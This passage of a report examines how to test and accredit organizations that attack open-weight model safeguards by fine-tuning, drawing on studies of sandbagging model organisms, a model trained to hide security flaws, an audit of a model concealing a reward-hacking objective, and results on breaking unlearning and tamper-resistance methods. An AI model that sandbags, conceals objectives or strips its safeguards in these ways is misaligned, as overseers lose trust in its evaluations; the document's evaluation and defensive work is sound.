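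The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 percentage points, but fine-tuning on a single example raised it by about 35. By the formula above, the attack recovered around 270% of the hidden ability, so it must have improved the model in some other way as well. An attacker wouldn't care whether fine-tuning had revealed a skill or taught it, but an organizer who uses the score with the password as a benchmark will set it too low. A better benchmark would be the score of the same model without its safeguard after the same fine-tuning.

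### A hidden skill that resists fine-tuning

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if almost any method can unlock a model, success shows only that the model was easy to unlock. They built a more difficult target, a model that looks for security flaws in computer code but reports only those that a weaker model, standing in for a human reviewer, would probably find anyway. Before they trained it to withhold anything, it found about 71% of the difficult flaws in their test set, compared with 8% for the weaker model.

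The researchers first trained the model on examples of the desired behavior, then on attempts to talk it into revealing more. Finally, they applied TAR, the tamper-resistance method whose original tests suffered from repeated seeds. To see whether the model still recognized the flaws it withheld, they checked its private reasoning. The organizer of a proficiency test would need a similar check, because a model that has lost the knowledge can look exactly like one that hides it well. If a tester fails to recover knowledge that isn't there, the organizer shouldn't count it as a miss.

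The finished model resisted attempts to extract its knowledge much better than earlier designs did. It even withstood fine-tuning on chat answers in pirate-style English, a known way to stop models from sandbagging that the researchers had not used in training it. However, the fine-tuning attacks lasted only 64 steps on ordinary chat, 16 on pirate English, and just two on answers to the security task itself, because that attack was much stronger. Finke and colleagues rate their own model as only partly resistant to training.

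This experiment applies to fine-tuning resistance better than the other planted-answer experiments do, because the knowledge is demonstrably present and a real tamper-resistance method protects it. But many published attacks on TAR ran for 500 or 1,000 steps, so a tester that ran an attack that long on this model might well succeed. The robustness score also averages over all the methods tried, whereas an organizer would need the result of the most successful one.

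### Four teams and one hidden objective

The experiments so far mainly rank methods, but an audit that Anthropic published in March 2025 tested people. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how it is scored, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

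Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate. That interval assumes the teams were similar, which nobody can check with one attempt each. Because there was only one target model, a team that succeeded may have been generally skilled or may have had the right idea for that particular model. The teams can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

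Success in an audit like this is also a poor guide to skill in removing safeguards. An auditor has to work out what is hidden in the model, while a fine-tuning attacker usually knows what to change, such as the model's refusal to discuss nerve agents, and has to find training that changes it without ruining the model. Someone who is excellent at forming hypotheses about strange behavior may still be bad at choosing training settings such as the learning rate.

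### A team that knew the right method but ran out of time

Taylor and colleagues also ran a blind exercise in which they mixed Cedar and Oak with three harmless models and asked a team of three or four people which of the five were sandbagging. Unlike the Anthropic audit, this exercise tested whether the team would accuse harmless models. Some of the models had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly switching languages.

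The team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune them. It estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Correct answer | Team's estimate before fine-tuning | Team's estimate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
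| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, but the team didn't have time to set up training on the hacking exercises, where Oak was sandbagging, and so wrongly changed its mind about Oak. It also never fine-tuned Yew. When the researchers later trained Oak on one correct example of a hacking exercise, its score jumped, so fine-tuning worked on both sandbagging models even though the team ended up identifying only one.

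The same thing could happen to an organization that tests fine-tuning resistance. Its attack may break a safeguard in the laboratory, but the organization may still miss the weakness in a paid job because adapting the software to a new model takes longer than the contract allows. An accreditation body would overlook this if it tested the attack and not the organization. The false accusations matter less for fine-tuning because others can check the altered model.

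The scoring rules may also have distorted the answers. To win, the team had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one no more than 50%, and Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its estimates for this reason. An organizer who wants honest probabilities could use the Brier score, the average squared difference between each estimate and the truth (1 for sandbagging, 0 for harmless). Lower is better, and participants do best on average by reporting what they believe. The estimates in the table score 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.45 after, while answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. The comparison is a little unfair because the team was playing by different rules, but it shows how much unjustified confidence can worsen a score.

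The team's results had been better in an earlier trial game because the models were simpler. Given five models and 40 person-hours, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues addressed the shortage of targets with AuditBench, a collection of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. The researchers made four models for each behavior by combining two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two methods of training the model not to confess.

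An AI agent replaced the human auditors. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as successful if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool. People could not repeat the test this way because they would remember the answer from their first run.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
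|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes many opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

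The first three tools helped because another AI supplied varied inputs. When the agent had to write its own passages for the model to continue, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. Some tools did harm, as when models that the researchers had pushed toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads. Common Criteria certifiers check a laboratory's list of tools in detail, but such a list would not have shown whether the agent used the tools or whether they helped.

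How the researchers trained the target mattered as much as the tool. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest of the target's four versions to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest version, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

An organizer can therefore change a tester's score by choosing different items. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies about 31% on those trained on conversations. The same agent with the same tool would score 71% if three quarters of the items were models trained on documents, but 45% if only a quarter were. A detection rate for fine-tuning attacks would depend in the same way on how many items relied on refusal training, TAR or filtered data, so an organizer should report a separate rate for each kind of safeguard.

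AuditBench measures tools as used by one particular agent, and a more capable agent might use them better. We can learn little about fine-tuning attacks from its percentages, because the agent only had to name a behavior and was not penalized for wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. The design is more useful than the percentages, because an organizer of a proficiency test could copy the large set of known answers, the several versions of each item and the repeated runs.

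### Three institutes test the same model

Government institutes have tried something closer to an interlaboratory comparison. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores they obtained on two public tests.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
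|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their first results differed by 6.5 percentage points. After sharing code and transcripts, the institutes traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how long it let the model write. In a test of fine-tuning resistance, a similar fault that lowered scores would make a safeguard look stronger than it is, and a tester working alone might never notice.

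The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for reading comprehension. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave more detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's, a gap more than 20 times as large as either institute's stated margin of error. Those margins don't measure how much better the model would do with a different prompt.

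The exercise compared organizations but wasn't meant to rank them. The institutes met weekly and helped each other find errors, which helps improve a method but would spoil a proficiency test. They also measured the capabilities of a model that nobody had trained to resist them.

### What changed when the institutes shared a setup

A second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The network released the results in July 2025, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise's two parts in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

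In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on 119 hacking tasks. They agreed to use the same tools, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and a fixed temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Each institute then varied some of these settings and held the rest constant.

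Most of the changes made little difference. Neither new instructions nor removing one of the tools had a significant effect. A higher temperature made one model perform worse but not the other. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model was mostly repeating unproductive steps. If a tester had reported only how much computing it used, those attempts would have looked more thorough than they were.

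This seems to conflict with the 2024 exercise, in which small differences had large effects. The mathematics scores in that exercise differed because of details that nobody had thought to compare. A likely explanation is that the institutes now shared much of their setup and changed one known setting at a time. If so, a common protocol would make fine-tuning testers agree more closely, but it could also lead them all to miss the same problems.

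Chance still had a large effect on the results. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others under the same settings. Two institutes that ran each task once could easily have reported different results. The statistical analysis doesn't show whether one institute was more skilled than another, because it has terms for the models, tasks and settings but none for the institute.

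The other part of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests, and the institutes had people grade the agents' behavior in nine languages. Two AI judges also graded it. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. A fine-tuning tester that relied on a lenient judge could count harmful answers as safe and wrongly report that a safeguard had withstood fine-tuning.

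None of the exercises described here scored several organizations on breaking the same tamper-resistant model. Finke and colleagues built that kind of model but attacked it themselves, and the institutes that tested a common model chose one without tamper resistance. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guide for outside testers in July 2026. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explains how to bring out a model's abilities but excludes tests of safeguards. The network's next guides will pay particular attention to AI agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

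## What current schemes for approving AI testers examine

In 2026, a cybersecurity industry body, a foundation owned by a Singapore government agency and the state of California each created a scheme for approving organizations that test AI. The operator of such a scheme can read an applicant's documents, check its staff's qualifications or review its proposed methods. The operator can also have the applicant test a target whose weaknesses the operator knows but hasn't disclosed, as the payment card industry does. Only this last check could show how many breakable safeguards a tester would miss, and the new schemes make little or no use of it.

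### CREST's two AI accreditations

CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, opened two AI accreditations within a month, and buyers could easily confuse them. The July accreditation is for firms that use AI in penetration testing (hacking a customer's systems with permission to find weaknesses). A firm can hold it without ever having tested an AI model. Simpson (2026), who announced the accreditation for CREST, describes requirements for how a firm governs and supervises its use of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) lists the first ten firms to receive it.

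CREST's August accreditation, Security Testing of AI, is for firms that test AI systems. According to Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, CREST assesses their technical expertise, practitioners, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind their conclusions. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, points out that a firm can offer such tests without being able to carry them out well. The assessment may well screen out firms that advertise AI testing but have done little to develop the ability. But neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* mentions an exercise in which firms have to find planted flaws, so the assessors apparently judge competence from what the firms show them.

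CREST wants testers to examine the whole system, including applications, prompts, data sources, memory and connected tools. This suits a company that has built a product on another company's model and worries that outsiders will trick the product into leaking customer records. But an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can discard the rest of the system and retrain the model. The announced scope doesn't mention fine-tuning or changes to the weights, so a firm could excel at the work CREST describes without ever having fine-tuned a model.

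Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This is a sensible foundation for testing a company's systems, but it would require a research group that specializes in attacking model weights to qualify in work it doesn't do.

CREST developed the standard with its members, some of which will seek the accreditation. These firms know the work, but they also have an interest in a standard that established firms can meet.

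### Singapore's accreditation for testing firms

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, run by the AI Verify Foundation, has a similar purpose. The foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It recognizes firms for their technical competence and "operational readiness" to evaluate AI systems within a defined scope (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*). The government announced the plan in May 2026, and the authority presented the scheme on 14 October as one of three AI safety initiatives (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026).

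The programme grew out of a project that had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The foundation promised to hold testing firms to a "meaningful and practical bar", but the article doesn't explain how the foundation would measure their skill. The intended customers are companies that want outsiders to jailbreak their products before release, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Jailbreaking usually means finding prompts that make a model break its rules. A firm that does this well has shown persistence and imagination, which would help with fine-tuning attacks, but it may have no experience of training models.

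### California's designation and its register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 creates a title that auditors can apply for, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register that they will have to join.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks, tools and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with sufficient technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the tester the going rate, but the payment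 can't depend on the result. This rule removes the most direct incentive to pass a weak safeguard, but a tester may still win more work by passing many models.

These criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add a test whose answer is hidden from applicants. It also has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and any member could propose such a test. Without one, an applicant may qualify with strong CVs and a plausible account of its methods. A designated organization must then report every year on its standards, methods, funding and governance, but not on how many weaknesses it finds or misses. The agency's procedures for suspending an organization must take account of conduct that casts doubt on its competence, but a missed weakness could count only if someone noticed it.

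No developer has to hire one of these organizations, but if someone sues a developer over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognized standard as relevant, though not conclusive. A developer that wants a favorable report for this purpose has little reason to hire the most capable attacker.

The law may not cover fine-tuning tests. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly's committee analysis *SB 813*, defined a covered audit to include assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard", which could have included a test of fine-tuning resistance. The final law covers audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law, so a fine-tuning test would probably count only if state law made the safeguard necessary. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 mentions fine-tuning or changes to weights.

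From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering a covered audit without registering. To register, an auditor files its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor must ensure that its team has the necessary knowledge and skills, but doesn't have to demonstrate them before registering.

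Two of the law's requirements could still help. The operating procedure must explain the basis for any claim the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. A tester that had measured its detection rate could report it there, but a tester that makes no such claims doesn't have to explain anything. The audit report must also describe its limitations, including matters within its scope that the auditor didn't assess. For a fine-tuning test, these should include the kinds of attack the tester left out.

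The law gives licensed accountants an easier way to meet its rules on reporting, independence and staff skills: they count as compliant if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards require competence, but an accountancy license is poor evidence that a firm has the technical skills for fine-tuning, such as choosing a learning rate.

### What the EU code expects of outside evaluators

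The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under the code, developers must give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Free access matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download after release, but it would let outsiders attack the weights before then.

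The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, also calls for outside evaluators with substantial expertise in the risk they examine and experience in evaluating models. The developer chooses these evaluators, so it is initially the one judging whether they are qualified. The chapter names fine-tuning as one technique for bringing out a model's abilities, and says evaluations should match the skill of realistic attackers. That is the right goal for a fine-tuning test, but the code includes no exercise to show whether an evaluator can meet it.

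### Certificates for managing AI

A tester may also advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organization uses to control its work. An auditor awards the certificate after checking that the organization has such a system for the AI it develops or uses, and that staff follow it.

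The auditor doesn't need to attack a model or watch anyone else attack one, so a tester that breaks every breakable safeguard could hold the same certificate as one that breaks half of them. A developer's certificate is just as uninformative about its safeguards. The rules for certifiers have the same focus. ISO/IEC 42006, which the German accreditation body DAkkS helped write, sets requirements for those who audit and certify AI management systems, and an auditor can do that work without ever having trained a model.

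Two draft standards deal more directly with testing. ISO/IEC 42007, which DAkkS expects to appear in late 2027, will provide guidance for people who design certification schemes for AI systems. It could encourage them to include tests with hidden answers, but it won't accredit anyone. ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An agreed red-teaming procedure would give an ISO/IEC 17025 assessor something to compare a tester's work with, but it would not ensure that testers search equally well.

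| Scheme or standard | What the examiner looks at | Target with a hidden answer | Fine-tuning or weight changes in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST, Security Testing of AI | People, methods, tools, quality controls, evidence | None announced | Not in the announced scope |
| CREST, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | How the firm governs its own use of AI | None announced | Not about testing AI models |
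| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Technical competence and readiness | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |
| California SB 813 | Documents, staff expertise, proposed methods, independence | Not required, but the agency could add one | Not named |
| California AB 1405 | Filed documents | No | Not named |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators' expertise and experience | No | Fine-tuning named as a technique |
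| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management of AI | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42007 and TS 42119-7 | Nobody yet, as both are drafts of guidance | Not applicable | Not settled |

Organizers of AI evaluations already use hidden answers, but usually to examine models rather than the organizations that test them. NIST, for example, has launched a program that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

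AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes somewhat closer to checking the auditor's performance. Sensiba, a firm that sells audits, reports that it received provisional accreditation while a "witness audit" was underway and will receive full accreditation once it completes that audit. Watching a real audit can reveal carelessness that wouldn't show up in documents, but the witness, like any visiting assessor, may not notice when the auditor misses a weakness.

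### Laws that call for auditors

Governments are creating demand for outside assessors before anyone has worked out how to rank them. Illinois now requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for California's. In Virginia, a legislative commission had until 1 November 2026 to report on whether the state should set up a framework for verification organizations. If the commission favored a framework, the General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required it to consider licensing those organizations too.

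In Congress, a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require frontier developers to obtain audits from designated verification organizations, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft as an expansion of the audit requirement from Illinois. Under a separate Senate bill, summarized in PolicyRisk's *S2615*, the government would first publish guidelines. A committee of up to 20 people would then have a year to recommend qualifications and accreditation rules for assessors, and could consider whether assessors should have to prove their skill.

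The White House released an accord with large AI companies on 29 September that calls on them to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that two developers could both keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality.

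The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys US bills, executive actions and industry proposals. It warns that even building an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor intends is notoriously difficult. The center's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), adds that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A law on open-weight models could fail in the same way if it required auditors to review the developer's procedures but not to test the model by attacking its weights.

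### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

In most of these plans, the developer chooses the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees.

Assignment would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient tester. It would also weaken the link between a tester's income and its verdicts, because a tough tester would keep receiving work. The fees might also make testers less dependent on free model access from developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, when it investigated an attack by the company's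 agents in 2026. Few small organizations could pay that much themselves.

A clearinghouse wouldn't make testers more skilled, though, and it would make the quality of accreditation more important. A conscientious developer can now hire the best attackers it can find, but under a clearinghouse it would have to accept any accredited tester. If accreditation were based on documents, the developer could end up with an independent team that misses half of all breakable safeguards.

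A clearinghouse would be unusually well placed to measure testers' skill. Because it would already pass models from developers to testers, it could run blind tests by occasionally including a model with a known weakness. It could also send one customer's model to two testers without telling either about the other, and investigate if only one of them broke it.

### Fathom's account of the buyer's problem

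Fathom, a nonprofit, has campaigned for laws on verification organizations. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that bill, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was seeking similar laws in other states. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a young market without shared rules on independence, agreed methods or recognized qualifications. A large company that wants its AI evaluated calls one of a few well-known evaluators.

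The essay relies on interviews with three people at firms that sell evaluation or compliance services. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, would build accreditation first because clients can't tell from outside which firms can do the work. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says she always has to help the client define what a good result would be. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN wants accreditors to oversee the auditors, since people will always suspect a firm that takes money from the company it examines. All three know the market well and could gain from accreditation that set their firms apart from cheaper competitors.

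When a firm has impressive staff profiles, Brown asks whether its people have ever done this work. An accreditor could find out by checking past jobs, but that would not be enough for fine-tuning attacks, because a team may have tested 50 models and missed half of the weaknesses each time without anyone finding out.

### Whether to accredit testers now

The argument for acting soon is that buyers are choosing testers anyway. A verdict of "not broken" is much stronger evidence when it comes from a tester with a high detection rate, but buyers can't tell which testers have one, and a developer may prefer whichever is cheaper.

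The UK government has weighed the benefits and drawbacks of certifying assurance processes. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, certification would quickly bring some consistency and might open foreign markets, but it could be expensive and put small providers at a disadvantage. The government pointed to the certification of cybersecurity products, where cost and delay had deterred many firms. It also feared that standards written for such a young market would be too static. ICAEW is an accountancy body whose members include firms that sell assurance. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government plans a consortium that would develop a voluntary code of ethics and a competency framework, as well as certification and accreditation for assurance professionals.

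The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws on similar grounds. According to Xinhua, it argued that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. This objection is weaker against SB 813, which requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to revise them regularly.

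Accreditation could keep testers using weak fine-tuning attacks. If an accreditor in the autumn of 2024 had judged testers by whether they could correctly run the attacks from the original TAR paper, those who copied the attacks faithfully, including the software fault, would have passed. They would then have wrongly reported that TAR resisted fine-tuning.

Accreditation could also shut out small groups, and the field is short of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). By that standard, a team that tests fine-tuning resistance must include people who are good at training models. Some of the best candidates may be university researchers who attack safeguards between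 other projects. They are unlikely to build a quality department, pay accreditation fees and qualify as penetration testers to do a few tests a year.

Both dangers depend heavily on what the accreditor examines. A scheme that approves a list of methods will favor those already known when the list is written, and one that checks procedures will favor firms with staff to write them. If the accreditor instead asks applicants to break a model it supplies, a new method is an advantage and three researchers can compete with a large firm. This test would provide information about applicants' skill, but the accreditor would have to keep replacing its models as attacks improved, and applicants would have to pay for their computing.

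Accreditation based on documents would help buyers avoid firms with poor records or obvious conflicts of interest. But it would not show which tester is better at attacking models, and it might stop buyers from asking. Even passing a test with planted flaws doesn't guarantee good work afterward, as the payment card industry's scanning vendors showed.

Even before a full scheme exists, a certifier could give buyers better information by requiring testers to publish which safeguards they have broken, what resources that took, and which attempts failed. This record wouldn't yield a detection rate, but it would show whether a tester had ever broken a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning.

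## A proficiency test for organizations that run fine-tuning attacks

An organizer can count a fine-tuning tester's misses only on models whose correct verdicts it already knows. The test proposed below draws on real experiments, but its rules, cost scale and three testers are invented.

### Safeguards that somebody has already broken

The quickest way to obtain a reference model is to use a published safeguard that a known attack can break. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked about ten such safeguards at up to five learning rates each. They counted the training steps until the model scored above 60% on the biology part of WMDP.

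| Safeguard | Score before the attack | Result at the lowest learning rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | Passed 60% after about 93 steps | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | Passed 60% after 120 steps | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% after 510 steps | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have reported that RMU, RepNoise and TAR held, so these models can reveal when a tester's search is too narrow. But testers can read the same results. The organizer could rebuild the safeguard on a different base model, but it would have to break the new version itself. The same safeguard can also vary in strength between models. Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration succeeded on 16% of requests against a TAR model with 1 billion parameters and on 26% against one with 8 billion.

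### Invented facts, taught and then suppressed

An organizer can invent the facts used in the test so that the answers aren't already published. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, generated random names and birth years and taught them to a language model until it answered 98% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. They then trained the model to hide the birth years, which lowered its score to 35%. When they attacked the model by training it on four fifths of the birth years, its score on the rest rose to 83%.

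The birthdays were random, so none of them could be worked out from the others. The attack must have brought back knowledge that was still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger changed only the first half of the model's layers when they taught the birthdays, and only the second half when they hid them. An organizer that built a model this way could keep a copy of the original second half and put it back to restore the knowledge. That would prove the facts were still in the model even if every attack the organizer knew had failed.

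The suppression method affects how hard the model is to break. In a separate experiment with the birthdays, the attack largely reversed RMU but recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy when either of two other methods had been used. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes another candidate for a hard item. After 1,000 steps of training on two of five suppressed topics, the model answered only nine of 60 questions on the other three.

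The choice of training data also tests the attacker's skill. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentences with the same form as the suppressed facts can bring those facts back even if they are about different people or things, whereas sentences about the same people or things in a different format did not. An organizer could supply both kinds and leave the tester to choose between them.

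### Models that never saw the facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model facts as well as recover them, so if the tester supplies the answers, the model's later success does not show whether the safeguard failed. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a planted secret. Training directly on the secret restored it in one to three steps, whichever part of the model the researchers had edited to suppress it, and even the unedited model took two. When they trained on text that did not contain the secret, the unedited model produced it with near certainty after one step, while the edited model's probability of producing it stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

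The organizer should therefore keep some facts back for scoring and include control models that never learned any of the facts. A tester that trains a control on the birthdays it has received, then tests it on the same birthdays, will get an almost perfect score and wrongly report that the safeguard is broken. A tester can avoid this error by leaving some of its birthdays out of training. It will find that the control can't answer questions about those birthdays and report that it recovered nothing.

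Controls also show how many answers a model can guess. Deeb and Roger ran their attack on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a worse case in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, where fine-tuning a model on questions about some fictional authors also significantly raised its score on questions about others. The model had never encountered those other authors, since the dataset appeared after its release, so the questions evidently contained patterns that gave away some answers.

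Feng and colleagues recommend limiting attackers to an "injection budget", a fixed amount of information they may add to the model. This limit is difficult to enforce for fine-tuning because the answers to 200 four-option questions amount to only 400 bits, and a set of model weights can store far more. Withholding the scored answers from the tester is simpler.

### Deep Ignorance as a source of controls

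A birthday control costs little, because the organizer skips the teaching. A control for real scientific knowledge is much more expensive, because somebody has to train a model from scratch without the relevant text. *Deep Ignorance* did this under a $476,000 computing contract. It trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens, one on unfiltered text and the others with text on dual-use biology filtered out. It released the models, so an organizer can download a matched pair.

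The difference in knowledge between the two models is fairly small. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35% on 868 biology questions, which excluded any that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer options alone. Each score has a sampling error of about three points. In the birthday experiments, the untaught model scored 31% and the taught one 98%, a gap of 67 points.

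The filtered model can also learn the missing biology. In the original study, it resisted 10,000 steps of training on scientific text, but Rosati and colleagues raised its score on the full set of WMDP biology questions from 41% to 62% in about 126 steps at their highest learning rate. The two studies used different sets of questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that how long a model takes to learn is a poor way to tell whether it is a control.

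Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, strengthened this conclusion. They rescaled some of the model's weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged but alters how it responds to training. After 293 updates, the rescaled filtered model answered 69% of its training questions correctly, the same as the unfiltered model, while the ordinary filtered model answered 59%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. An organizer therefore needs the training record to be sure that a model was never trained on the facts.

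Other training methods could provide items that take longer to teach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared how much medical text an attacker needed to bring 1.8-billion-parameter models up to the level of an unfiltered one. The attacker needed 13 times as much text as with RMU when individual tokens had been removed from the training data, but only 1.5 times as much when whole documents had been removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppressed medical knowledge during training, and their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much text as one protected by filtering alone. These models would suit a test of how efficiently a tester can teach new material, which the organizer should score separately from recovery.

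### Why no safeguard is known to be unbreakable

A set of reference models should ideally include a safeguard that no attack can break, so that "not broken" is certainly the right verdict, but no such safeguard is available. An attacker who has facts the model lacks can always train the model on them, and recent theory has ruled out two more promising routes to a guarantee.

The first is to make training fail. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues enlarged certain quantities in the weights so much that ordinary fine-tuning became unstable. They also proved that an attacker can undo this protection by making the model larger. Making it *k* times its original size lets the attacker reduce the enlarged quantity to its *k*th root, so a value of 10,000 falls to 100 if the model doubles and to 10 if it quadruples.

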